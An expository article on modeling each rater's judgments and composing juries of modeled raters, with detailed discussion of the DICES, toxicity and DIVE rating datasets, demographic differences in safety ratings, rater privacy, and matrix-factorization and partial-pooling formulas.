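# Predicting each rater's judgment and choosing whose count: annotator-level models and jury learning

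## From one majority label to a model of each rater

Many machine learning systems learn from human judgments. For example, a company that wants software to detect toxic comments pays people, called raters or annotators, to mark many comments as toxic or harmless. It then trains a model to predict how they would mark other comments. Raters make mistakes and differ in what they find acceptable, so developers usually collect several judgments of each item and then have to decide how to handle disagreements.

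Dataset builders usually combine raters' answers by vote. The answer that most raters gave becomes the item's only label, the majority label, and the model trains on it as if it were a fact about the item. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 346 papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 in *The Consensus Trap*, criticize the majority vote but still describe it as standard practice.

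An annotator-level model predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge a new item. Developers can then choose whose judgments count after collecting the data, look at the consequences and choose again. The best-known form is jury learning. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the developer chooses which raters, or groups of raters, get seats on a jury, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the result.

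### One item, three records

Suppose five raters, A to E, read a chatbot's reply. A, B and D call it safe, while C and E call it unsafe. (The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) uses the same three-to-two split as its example.) The developer can store this result in three ways.

| Record | What the developer stores | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | safe | the more common answer | the fact that anyone disagreed |
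| Soft label | 60% safe, 40% unsafe | the size of the disagreement | who disagreed |
| Individual record | A safe, B safe, C unsafe, D safe, E unsafe | each rater's answer | each rater's reasons and doubts |

Five raters choosing between two answers can produce 32 patterns of votes. Sixteen of those patterns, including the unanimous one, give the majority label "safe", so a model trained on majority labels is given the same label for this contested reply as for a reply that all five raters called safe. Ten patterns give the soft label of 60% safe, and only the individual votes show which of the ten occurred.

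The soft label is clearly better than the majority label, and it is enough for some purposes. But suppose a second reply also splits three to two, and this time A and B call it unsafe. A developer whose audience thinks like C and E should worry about the first reply but not the second, yet even perfectly accurate soft labels would be identical for the two. Soft labels also lose patterns across items. If C and E dissent together whenever the subject is religion, they probably share a view. If the dissenters change from one item to the next, unclear wording is a more likely cause.

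Computing a soft label from individual ratings discards the record of who gave which rating. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with separate tasks for predicting an item's soft label and predicting a particular rater's answer. In one example, four raters scored the sarcasm of a reply at 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale, which yields a soft label of one half on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3. The three best systems overall all predicted the individual raters' answers first and derived the soft labels from those predictions. The systems differed in many other respects, so this doesn't prove that predicting individuals first is better, but it does suggest that a developer can predict each rater's answer without losing accuracy on the soft label.

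A platform also has to decide whether to remove a comment or leave it up, and a soft label of 40% unsafe doesn't determine that decision without a rule. If the rule is to follow the larger number, the result is the same as using the majority label. Gordon and colleagues argue in *Jury Learning* that developers often have good reason to want another rule. LGBTQ+ raters may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general population, and when doctors disagree about a scan, a developer may want to give more weight to those with particular training.

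In principle, the developer could collect new ratings from the right people, and *Jury Learning* concedes that this works for a team that knows its audience in advance and has the budget. But the dataset behind that paper holds 107,620 comments with five ratings each, more than half a million judgments, and the developer would need fresh ratings for each new audience. *Towards Model-Based Data Acquisition for Subjective Multi-Task NLP Problems* (Kanclerz, Bielaniewicz and Gruza, 2023) likewise calls the rating of subjective material "often very expensive and time-consuming". Most developers therefore reuse datasets that somebody else collected. They inherit that person's way of settling disagreements, and if the dataset keeps only majority labels, they cannot tell whether the people they care about dissented.

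Annotator-level models don't remove this expense. They need several ratings per item, each linked to the rater who gave it, and *ACTOR* (2023) says they require a "huge amount" of such data. It proposes active learning, in which the developer requests only the ratings expected to improve the model most. With about 30% of the rating budget, this gave results comparable to full training. *Who and What?* (2026) warns that needing many ratings per item can shut out research groups with little money, and recommends getting more out of existing datasets. The developer can save money on a second or third audience by reusing the individual records from the first collection.

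### How far a majority label can mislead

A measurement in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) greatly strengthened the case for keeping each rater's labels. The paper examined why toxicity classifiers got excellent test scores when people who encountered them in practice complained of obvious mistakes. The usual score was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). On a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, the best published model scored 0.95 against the merged labels.

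The 2021 paper examined how well such a classifier agrees with individual raters. For the reply above, a classifier that outputs "safe" matches the majority label but agrees with only three of the five raters. No other single answer would agree with more of them. The more items divide raters this way, the lower the maximum agreement any such classifier can reach.

Some of the disagreement is carelessness, which shouldn't count against a classifier. Gordon and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's output with the label each rater would give most often if they judged the same comment repeatedly. They could estimate how often raters depart from their usual answer because the Jigsaw data contain about 100,000 repeat judgments. If a rater departs from it with probability $p$, two answers to the same question differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $p$ can be calculated from how often raters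 contradict themselves. On comments where raters split about six to four, they contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts $p$ near 0.18.

After this correction, an imaginary classifier that always outputs the majority label scored 0.73. Against merged labels the same classifier scores 1.0 by construction.

*Jury Learning* and many later accounts report the result as a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first number belongs to a real model and the second to the imaginary one. The drop is similar for a single trained model, which scored 0.973 on merged labels and 0.726 against the individual raters. The 0.73 also depends on how one estimates carelessness. A second method put the imaginary classifier at 0.81, and with no correction it scored 0.70. So 0.73 is a rough estimate, but each version leaves a large gap.

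The gap varies by task. After the correction, the classifier that always gives the majority answer reached 99.7% accuracy on identifying which sense of a word a sentence used, 91.1% on small photographs of everyday objects and animals, and only 62.6% on the credibility of news articles.

Developers now also use merged human labels to check AI judges, which are large language models that rate other models' output in place of people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested this check with five commercial models on toxicity ratings. It picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method picked. Part of the problem is the rating form. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable has to tick one box, so even the individual record shows a firm opinion that the rater didn't hold.

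### Noise around a true answer, or information

The choice of record reflects a dispute over what it means when raters disagree. The older position holds that each item has a true answer and that raters report it with errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper about patient records, is the classic statement of this position. Its method estimates how often each observer errs, even when nobody knows the patient's true response. It alternates between estimating the probable true answers from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers, until the estimates converge.

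Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, give the general form of these latent-truth models. With $z$ for the hidden true answer, $y_j$ for the answer of rater $j$ and $a_j$ for that rater's error pattern, the probability of a set of ratings is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_z p(z)\prod_j p(y_j \mid z, a_j).$$

This model also needs the individual record, and it weights each rater's answer by that rater's accuracy. Suppose C and E are right nine times in ten and the other three only six times in ten, and that safe and unsafe replies are equally common. The odds that the disputed reply is unsafe are then $(0.9/0.1)^2 \times (0.4/0.6)^3$, or 24 to 1. The model sides with the minority because it treats C and E as more accurate judges of the same true label, $z$. An annotator-level model has no $z$. It estimates the probability of an answer given the item and the rater, so it can confidently predict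 "safe" from A and "unsafe" from C without treating either answer as a mistake.

The newer position, perspectivism, holds that some disagreement is information. Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote in *Truth Is a Lie* that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their raters judged how two medical terms in a sentence were related, and they disagreed over whether a drug caused a disease or had it as a side effect. Both readings were sensible, so the disagreement was information about the sentence. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, later distinguished a weak version of perspectivism, which gathers many views but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, which keeps all the labels through training or testing. Annotator-level models belong to the strong version.

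The latent-truth view is plausible where something other than opinion could check the answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to dentists' assessments of teeth and anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health. It also suits the question of whether a photograph shows a cat. It is much harder to say what the hidden true answer would be for harassment, offensiveness or irony. Munir and colleagues recount a study of tweets from Chicago in which student raters saw less aggression than community members did. One can call the students inaccurate or say that the two groups applied different standards, but an average of their ratings describes neither group's judgment.

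Many tasks fall in between. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, conclude that no clear set of tasks is free of disagreement; people differ even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the rater, the data and the context, and finds it in seemingly objective tasks too. Cabitza and colleagues cite 13 radiologists who diagnosed 427 images, none of whom agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. They take this as evidence that the majority represented hardly anyone. A defender of latent truth would answer that the patients either had the condition or did not, and that 11% is an error rate. The choice between these interpretations depends on whether a later fact, such as a surgeon's finding, could show some raters to be wrong, not on the disagreement rate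 alone.

### From ratings to a verdict

The method has four steps. First, the developer records every judgment with the identity of the rater who gave it, and usually some background details such as age, gender or political affiliation. The data may be dense, with many raters judging every item, or sparse, with only a few raters per item. Crowdsourced data are mostly sparse.

The developer then trains an annotator-level model on these records. In jury learning, this model is based on the kind of recommender system that predicts how much a viewer will like a film. The developer can choose any rater whose judgments the model has learned, and these raters make up the rater pool.

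The jury is a limited set of modeled raters. Its composition is the rule for how many seats go to which raters or groups. For example, six seats might go to conservatives and six to liberals, with the program drawing the individuals at random from the pool.

Finally an aggregation rule, such as a majority, a mean or a ranked vote, combines the jurors' predicted judgments into one decision, the verdict.

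Suppose the model predicts that A, B and D would call a new, unrated reply safe and that C and E would call it unsafe. A jury of all five, deciding by majority, returns "safe". A jury of A, C and E returns "unsafe" by two votes to one. The predictions and the aggregation rule are the same in both cases. Only the jury's composition differs, and it is written down where anyone with access to the system can read it and object to it. People who recruit raters for a majority label make the same kind of choice, often without noticing.

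The developer can seat only raters who are in the pool, and can select them only by characteristics that the dataset records. *Jury Learning* suggests collecting these characteristics in a short survey when raters begin their work. If the survey leaves out religion, for example, the developer can't later reserve seats for religious raters.

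## Datasets that record each rater's judgment, and DICES in particular

A developer can compose a jury only if the dataset links each rating to its rater and records the attributes used to select jurors. Each rater's identifier has to stay the same across items. Otherwise a model can't learn which ratings came from the same person. Each rater also has to judge enough items to show a pattern in their ratings.

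Each group also needs enough raters. The jury learning system of Gordon and colleagues draws many juries that fit the chosen composition, so its interface blocks any group too small to supply them and directs the developer to collect more data. Some characteristics are hard to record with tick boxes, and for these Gordon and colleagues suggest using the raters' own words and picking individual jurors by hand.

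Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 survey of datasets that keep each rater's labels separate, only a few of which reported anything about who the raters were. Researchers have released more datasets with this information since then, but documentation doesn't always help developers find them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format with fields for the number of human labels per item, the raters' demographics and any sensitive personal information. The format has no dedicated field for how many items each rater judged, which a developer planning a jury needs to know just as much.

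### The design of DICES

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) meets most of these requirements unusually well. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. The conversations have at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply in the context of the earlier turns.

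The dataset has two parts. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations, so researchers can compare groups of raters on identical material. The paper's results for this part cover the 104 raters who remained after a quality check. In DICES-990, 173 raters (93 in India and 80 in the US) each judged some of the 990 conversations, and every conversation got 60 to 70 ratings.

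The provocations often failed. In-house staff rated more than 40% of the 350 conversations as benign, and most of these were banter. The rest were split evenly among debatable, moderate and extreme. Nearly 22% of the conversations dealt with race and 14% with politics.

The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit ten raters for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Without this crossing, a pool can contain plenty of older people and plenty of Black people but hardly any older Black people, so a developer can't seat jurors from that combination or tell an effect of age from an effect of ethnicity. The actual pool was less even. Of the 104 raters left after the quality check, 49 were Gen Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. The skew came from recruitment, as 56 of the original 123 raters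 were Gen Z. Ethnicity was closer to even, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine and 21 Asian raters, plus 13 multiracial raters, a group the plan didn't include.

Each DICES-350 rater answered 16 safety questions about each reply: eight about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about politics and two about company policy, such as whether the chatbot promoted a brand. (DICES-990 has 24 questions.) Raters could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". A rater's overall rating of a conversation is unsafe if they answered "Yes" to any question, unsure if they gave no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if every answer was "No". Of the 36,400 overall ratings, 33% are unsafe, just over 60% are safe and 6% are unsure.

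This rule is strict, so small mistakes can have a large effect. If a rater ticks "Yes" by accident on one question in a hundred, that rater will mark about 15% of harmless conversations as unsafe, because $1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.15$. The rule also merges very different complaints. If one rater objects to a slur and another only notes that the chatbot took up a controversial political topic, a jury that contains both would count them as agreeing. DICES keeps the 16 separate answers, so a developer can drop the politics question, or require two "Yes" answers, and recompute every rater's judgment without asking the raters again.

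### Where experts and the crowd disagree

Every conversation in DICES-350 also has a label from a trust and safety expert, and a group of five experts then checked each label. These experts work in-house, write the guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true.

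Much of the gap between the crowd's labels and the expert's could come from the majority vote rather than from lenient raters. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters call unsafe still gets the majority label "safe". A third of all ratings were "unsafe", so a sizable minority of the crowd may have shared the expert's concern about many conversations. Flagging every conversation that at least a third of raters called unsafe would have produced a different gap, possibly in the other direction.

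The experts also had inside knowledge of the guidelines, and some of their extra "unsafe" labels presumably reflect company policy that ordinary raters didn't know or didn't share. The 34% figure is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but it does mean that a large jury drawn at random from this pool, deciding by majority, would usually pass the 30% of conversations that only the experts flagged.

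### Dense and sparse ratings

The toxicity dataset used in jury learning comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, for which Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people, who judged comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. They found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, and that tuning Jigsaw's toxicity classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Gordon and colleagues describe this tuning as a simple offset, up or down, for each rater, but even that requires rater identifiers.

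In the version that Gordon and colleagues used, raters scored comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each rater judged at least 20 comments, and a small fraction judged more. The average was about 31, so that small fraction must have supplied more than a third of all the ratings.

| | Toxicity dataset | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 107,620 comments | 350 conversations | 990 conversations |
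| Raters, before quality checks | 17,280 | 123 | 173 |
| Ratings per item | 5 | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Items per rater | at least 20 | 350 | about 420 on average |
| Attributes for choosing jurors | gender, race, age, education, politics, parenthood, importance of religion | gender, race, age, education | gender, race, age, education, country |

In the toxicity dataset, a rater who judged 20 comments shares a comment with at most 80 of the other 17,279 raters. In DICES-350, every rater judged all 350 conversations, so a researcher can see directly whether any two raters tend to agree. For most pairs in the toxicity dataset, a model has to infer this from their judgments of different comments.

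Dense ratings also let a developer check a jury model against real votes. The developer can pick any 12 DICES-350 raters, hide their votes on some conversations, have the model predict the jury's verdicts, and compare these with the verdicts from the hidden votes. No comment in the toxicity dataset has more than five votes, so a developer can't check a 12-person verdict this way.

A model learns about far more kinds of language from the sparse dataset's 107,620 comments than from the 350 conversations in DICES-350, however many people rated each conversation. Its larger pool of raters also gives a developer a much better chance of filling a narrowly defined jury seat, such as one for a conservative Black mother who considers religion important. DICES-350 has 23 Black raters and doesn't record their politics, religion or parenthood.

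Five ratings are, however, a shaky guide to what a larger population thinks about any one item. Suppose 33% of all potential raters would call a conversation unsafe, and the rest would not. The majority label for the whole population is then "safe". If a developer draws five raters at random, the probability that at least three of them say "unsafe" is

$$10(0.33)^3(0.67)^2+5(0.33)^4(0.67)+(0.33)^5\approx 0.20.$$

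So about one panel in five produces the wrong majority, even though every rater is consistent. With 15 raters, the probability falls to about 8%. The soft label is also unreliable with few raters. Its standard error (the typical error due to the random choice of raters) is 21 percentage points with five raters and less than 5 with 104.

By the same arithmetic, DICES gives less precise estimates for small groups. With 23 Black raters, the standard error for one conversation is about 10 points. If a combination such as older Latine raters has only eight members, the standard error is about 17 points, not much smaller than for an ordinary panel of five.

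### What the ratings show about groups

One DICES conversation shows how much the choice of raters can matter. A person proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies "Great!" and promises to be there when the person returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of 104 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among these raters, 36% of White raters (9 of 25) and 70% of Black raters (16 of 23) called it unsafe. If a developer draws five of those White raters at random, the chance that most of them called it unsafe is 23%. For five of the Black raters, the chance is 86%.

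A single example can be unrepresentative, so Homan and colleagues also analyzed both parts of DICES together: 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 overall judgments. They used Bayesian multilevel models. In simplified form, the model for rater $i$ and conversation $j$ is

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_kX_k+\varepsilon.$$

$y_{ij}$ is the judgment, coded 0 for safe, 1 for unsure and 2 for unsafe. $\alpha_i$ is how readily rater $i$ calls things unsafe compared with other raters, and $\gamma_j$ is how unsafe raters in general find conversation $j$. Each $X$ records whether the rater belongs to a particular group, each $\beta$ is the effect of belonging to it, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The model is multilevel because it estimates effects for individual raters and conversations as well as for groups. It is Bayesian because it gives a probability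 distribution for each effect, so the researchers can say, for example, that an effect is 90% likely to be positive.

Intersectional versions of the model add terms for combinations of demographic traits. These terms can capture, for example, how South Asian women differ from other raters beyond the separate effects of being South Asian and being a woman.

For most groups, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters of either gender to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe. DICES-350's simplified ethnicity variable puts both groups in the category "Asian", so a developer who reserves a jury seat for an Asian woman might get a strict juror or a lenient one, depending on whom the program draws.

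The paper's findings about Indigenous raters are uncertain because the dataset has only ten such raters. Their ratings varied most with the severity of the content. The estimated chance that they would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for White raters. The paper also estimates that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

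The age result can't be used as it stands. The paper calls age a strong predictor, but says in one place that older groups gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe".

South Asian raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first round of DICES-990 to 11% in DICES-350, and this change is similarly hard to interpret. The DICES-350 raters all lived in the US, while more than half of the DICES-990 raters lived in India. The later version of the paper, *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that its South Asian category mixes race, ethnicity and nationality. The drop could therefore reflect different people as much as different conversations. The two versions also differ on which set of conversations was more harmful.

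The most useful result for jury learning may be that demographic variables explained little additional variation in judgments. A model with only a baseline for each rater and each conversation accounted for 59% of the variation. Adding demographic groups brought this to 60%, and adding their combinations left it there. A rater's baseline already absorbs whatever that rater's background contributes, so the result doesn't show that groups are irrelevant. But once a model has hundreds of ratings from a person, adding the person's demographic group barely improves its predictions of how they will judge. Group membership is most useful for raters with few ratings, as is usual in sparse data.

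### DIVE, a newer dataset for generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of data collection to AI-generated images. Its dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), has 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The study recruited 23 to 25 raters for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each judged about 50 pairs, so each pair has about 32 ratings.

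Raters scored on a five-point scale how harmful they found an image themselves and, separately, how harmful others would find it. A plain "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish the two. Raters gave lower scores for harm to themselves, and demographic groups differed more on that question. If one picks a woman and a man at random, the woman gives the higher score for harm to herself with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater, the probability is 0.57. For harm to others, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.53. A developer who wants jurors to give their own views should therefore be careful about using ratings of what other people would find offensive.

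All these differences are small compared with the variation inside each group. Groups defined by a combination of traits are somewhat more cohesive. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Gen Z raters as a whole scored about 1.04 and Black Gen Z raters about 1.4. Combinations of age and gender showed no significant effect.

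The researchers then simulated ordinary panels of five. They counted the images that a panel from one group would probably flag and a panel of everybody else would probably pass, so that the result depended on the choice of panel. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, this happened with 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category, or about 6%.

DIVE was deliberately weighted toward disputed images, so its disagreement rates don't describe generated images in general. The images come from an earlier collection, in which one person submitted each image as unsafe and five raters trained in safety policy then checked it. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images on which these six people were split. Clearly divided cases make up 53% of DIVE, compared with about 17% of the earlier collection.

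This selection also makes it harder to compare experts with ordinary raters. In DIVE, the trained raters often passed images in the bias category that the diverse raters found harmful, the reverse of the main pattern in DICES. But 36% of the images were ones that all five trained raters had passed, which made it more likely that experts would appear to miss harm. Together, the two datasets don't support a general claim that experts are either stricter or more lenient than ordinary raters.

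DIVE is also less suited to juries than its size suggests. Each of the 30 combinations supplied roughly one rating per image, which is enough to describe how a combination judges images overall but not how its members disagree about a particular image. Each rater also judged only 50 images, which gives a model much less data on each potential juror than DICES-350 does.

### Who cannot be seated

DICES has millions of individual answers but covers only 1,340 conversations, all from one source corpus. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might reveal patterns that depend more on content. DICES's raters lived in two countries. DIVE's raters lived in the US or the UK, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed in advance to see harmful material. The last condition is hard to avoid ethically, but it probably excludes some of the people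 such images would hurt most.

The categories are coarse, and they don't match between datasets. The DICES survey offered "East or South-East Asian" as a single option, while DIVE counted Southeast Asians as South Asian and people from the Middle East as East Asian. A rater with a Filipino background would belong to different groups in the two datasets, and a developer who pooled the raters by label would mix the groups.

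The DICES survey had no questions about politics or religion. It did have questions about sexual orientation, transgender identity, disability and native language, but the public files don't include the answers. Gordon and colleagues give the ability to include LGBTQ+ raters as a reason for using a jury, but a developer can't do this with the public DICES data.

### Privacy and consent

Leaving out sexual orientation and disability makes DICES less useful for composing juries, but it also protects the raters. According to the TensorFlow dataset catalog, the public DICES-350 file has one row for each rater and conversation, with the rater's identifier, gender, age group, education and ethnicity, their answers, and the time they gave them. The file contains no names. But two genders, three age groups and five ethnic categories make 30 combinations, which leaves an average of about four of the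 123 raters in each, and education divides them further. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part might well be able to find that person's rows and read 5,600 of their answers, many of them about race, politics and sex.

Merging small groups reduces this risk only if the public file merges them too. Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into the category "Other" to preserve their anonymity, and combined several Indigenous identities partly for the same reason. However, the public file also includes each rater's ethnicity as originally reported. That field helps developers separate East Asian from South Asian jurors, but it also helps anyone trying to identify a rater.

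The DICES raters signed a consent form, and they could skip any demographic question or leave the study at any time. The form let Google use or share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", including by publishing the ratings, and required the raters to keep the study confidential for five years. According to the demographic survey, however, their responses would "only be shared in the aggregate" with Google, and possibly as part of a publication or data release, and a rater identifier would link these responses to their ratings. One can reconcile this wording with the public file, but a rater could reasonably have expected the file to contain group totals rather than a row for every judgment.

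It is also difficult for raters to withdraw their data. Under the form, they can request deletion of their personal data, but Google can keep data that doesn't identify them. The public license allows anyone to copy and repost the dataset, so a deletion wouldn't remove the data from existing copies. DIVE's raters agreed to the use of their data for research, but it is unclear whether they agreed to be modeled as jurors in a commercial product.

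Jury learning makes these questions more pressing because its interface shows the developer each juror's recorded background and all of their past ratings. This helps the developer judge whether a prediction is plausible, but it also exposes the rater's information to anyone with access to the system. An annotator-level model also attributes opinions to raters on material they never saw. The DICES consent form covers machine learning in broad terms but doesn't mention a model that imitates a particular rater or votes in their place.

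## How a model predicts one rater's judgment

A dataset of individual ratings is a table with a row for each item and a column for each rater, and most of its cells are empty. For the toxicity dataset behind jury learning, the table has almost 1.9 billion cells, of which about one in 3,500 contains a judgment. An annotator-level model estimates the missing ratings, including how each rater would judge comments written later.

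Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, describe the data as triplets $(x_i, a_j, y_{ij})$. Here $x_i$ is the text of item $i$, $a_j$ is rater $j$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that this rater gave this item. (Homan and colleagues used the two letters the other way round.) If $r_j$ stands for whatever the model has about the rater, the task is to estimate

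$$p(y_{ij}\mid x_i, r_j).$$

$r_j$ may be just an identifier, or it may include the rater's demographic groups or past ratings. For numerical ratings, many models output a single predicted rating, $\hat y_{ij}$, instead of a probability for each answer.

### New items and new raters

A jury usually has to judge a new item, such as a comment just posted, using jurors drawn from a pool of known raters. Gordon and colleagues point out that recommending films is easier, because a film service can predict whether you will like a film partly from what other viewers thought of it. Nobody has rated the new comment yet. Recommender engineers call this the cold start problem, and every item in jury learning has it.

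Methods that identify an item only by its number don't work well for new items. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) use one such method, probabilistic matrix factorization, as a baseline in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It learns a vector for each rater and each item from the ratings alone, so it can predict ratings of a new item only from each rater's general habits. The multilevel model that Homan and colleagues fitted to DICES has the same limit, because it estimates the severity of each conversation from that conversation's own ratings. To predict how jurors would rate a new item, a model has to use the item's text.

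A developer may also want to predict the judgments of someone who isn't in the training data, such as a platform user who has never rated anything. If other people have rated the item, the model has evidence of how people generally see it. If the item is new too, the model has only the text and whatever the developer knows about the person's background.

Test results can combine predictions for raters the model saw in training with predictions for new raters. Xu and colleagues kept training and test items separate but let raters appear in both sets. The overlap in raters was 92% for their dataset of offensive comments and 40% for the toxicity dataset. The error on offensive comments therefore mostly reflects predictions for known raters, while the error on toxicity also depends heavily on predictions for new ones.

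### Two raters and one comment

A small formula contains most of what the models need:

$$\hat y_{ij}=m_i+b_j+v_i\cdot u_j.$$

$m_i$ is the item's base score, and $b_j$ is the rater's offset, or how much higher or lower this rater scores items in general. The vector $v_i$ describes the item's content, and $u_j$ describes the rater's sensitivities. The model multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products.

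Suppose a comment has a base score of 1.4 on the toxicity scale from 0 to 4, and the vector (0.6, −0.2). Rater A has an offset of −0.5 and the vector (0.5, 1.0). Rater B has an offset of 0.3 and the vector (1.0, 0.4). The predictions are

$$\hat y_A=1.4-0.5+(0.6)(0.5)+(-0.2)(1.0)=1.0,$$

$$\hat y_B=1.4+0.3+(0.6)(1.0)+(-0.2)(0.4)=2.22.$$

The offsets alone would have given 0.9 and 1.7, so the content of this comment widens the gap between the two raters.

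It can also reverse the gap. The entries in a learned vector aren't labeled, but if the first tracked insults aimed at a group and the second tracked swearing, the comment above would be a politely worded slur. A comment with the same base score and the vector (−0.8, 1.0) would be full of swearing but insult nobody in particular. A's predicted rating for it is 1.5 and B's is 1.3, so B is more lenient here despite being the stricter rater overall. A model with only an offset for each rater can't represent this reversal, because it would put B 0.8 points above A on every comment.

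### A separate output for each rater

Three designs from before 2025 are now history as finished systems, though newer models reuse their parts. In the simplest, each rater has a separate output layer, called a head. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, started from BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. All raters share BERT, and each rater's head converts its 768 numbers into that rater's answer. Training minimizes

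$$\sum_i\sum_{j\in R_i}\ell\big(y_{ij},\,p^{(j)}(y\mid x_i)\big),$$

where $R_i$ is the set of raters who judged item $i$, $p^{(j)}$ is the output of rater $j$'s head, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the rater's actual answer a lower probability. Empty cells don't enter the sum. Every label adjusts the shared text model, but it adjusts only one head.

In terms of the two-rater example, a head holds one rater's offset and vector, but the vector has 768 entries instead of two. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tried training a complete model for each rater, which can take prohibitively long, and using a single output layer that gives all the raters' answers at once. They took a majority vote over all the predicted answers rather than composing juries, and they used the predicted disagreement to measure how uncertain the result was.

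Their hate speech data had 18 raters with about 4,800 posts each, and their emotion data had 82 raters with about 2,400 each, but most raters in the toxicity dataset judged only around 20 comments. Twenty labels can't determine a head's 768 weights, because infinitely many settings fit those labels equally well and give different predictions for the next comment. Mokhberian and colleagues found that heads for such raters stay under-trained. On a dataset of offensive tweets, the accuracy gap between the quarter of raters with the fewest labels and everyone else was 0.14 with separate heads and 0.06 with their design.

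### Partial pooling

The usual remedy is partial pooling, which estimates each rater separately but borrows information from the others. *PEBS* (2026), a paper about models that score chatbot responses, gives the standard formula. Let $\theta_j$ be any property of rater $j$, such as the offset. The estimate is a blend:

$$\hat\theta_j=\omega_j\,\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\hat\theta_{\text{pool}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

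The estimate $\hat\theta_j^{\text{own}}$ comes from the rater's own labels, and $\hat\theta_{\text{pool}}$ comes from everyone's. $\tau^2$ is the variance of the property across raters, which is large when they really differ. $V_j$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate, which is large when the rater has few labels. The weight $\omega_j$ approaches 1 when the rater has very many labels and 0 when the rater has very few, in which case the rater's estimate approaches the pooled value.

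Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that raters' true offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and single ratings scatter around the rater's usual level with a standard deviation of 1 point. For a rater with 20 labels, $\tau^2=0.25$, $V_j=1/20=0.05$ and $\omega_j\approx 0.83$. If rater A's 20 ratings average 0.6 points below those comments' base scores, the blended offset is −0.5, the value in the example. A rater with 350 labels, as in DICES-350, has a weight of 0.99.

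So 20 labels are enough for a decent estimate of how strict a rater is, but they are much less informative about narrower tendencies. If only two of the 20 comments concern religion, the sampling variance of the rater's reaction to religious insults is 1/2, and with the same $\tau^2$ the weight falls to one third. If the rater scored those two comments 1.5 points above what the offset predicts, the model predicts a reaction of only 0.5 points.

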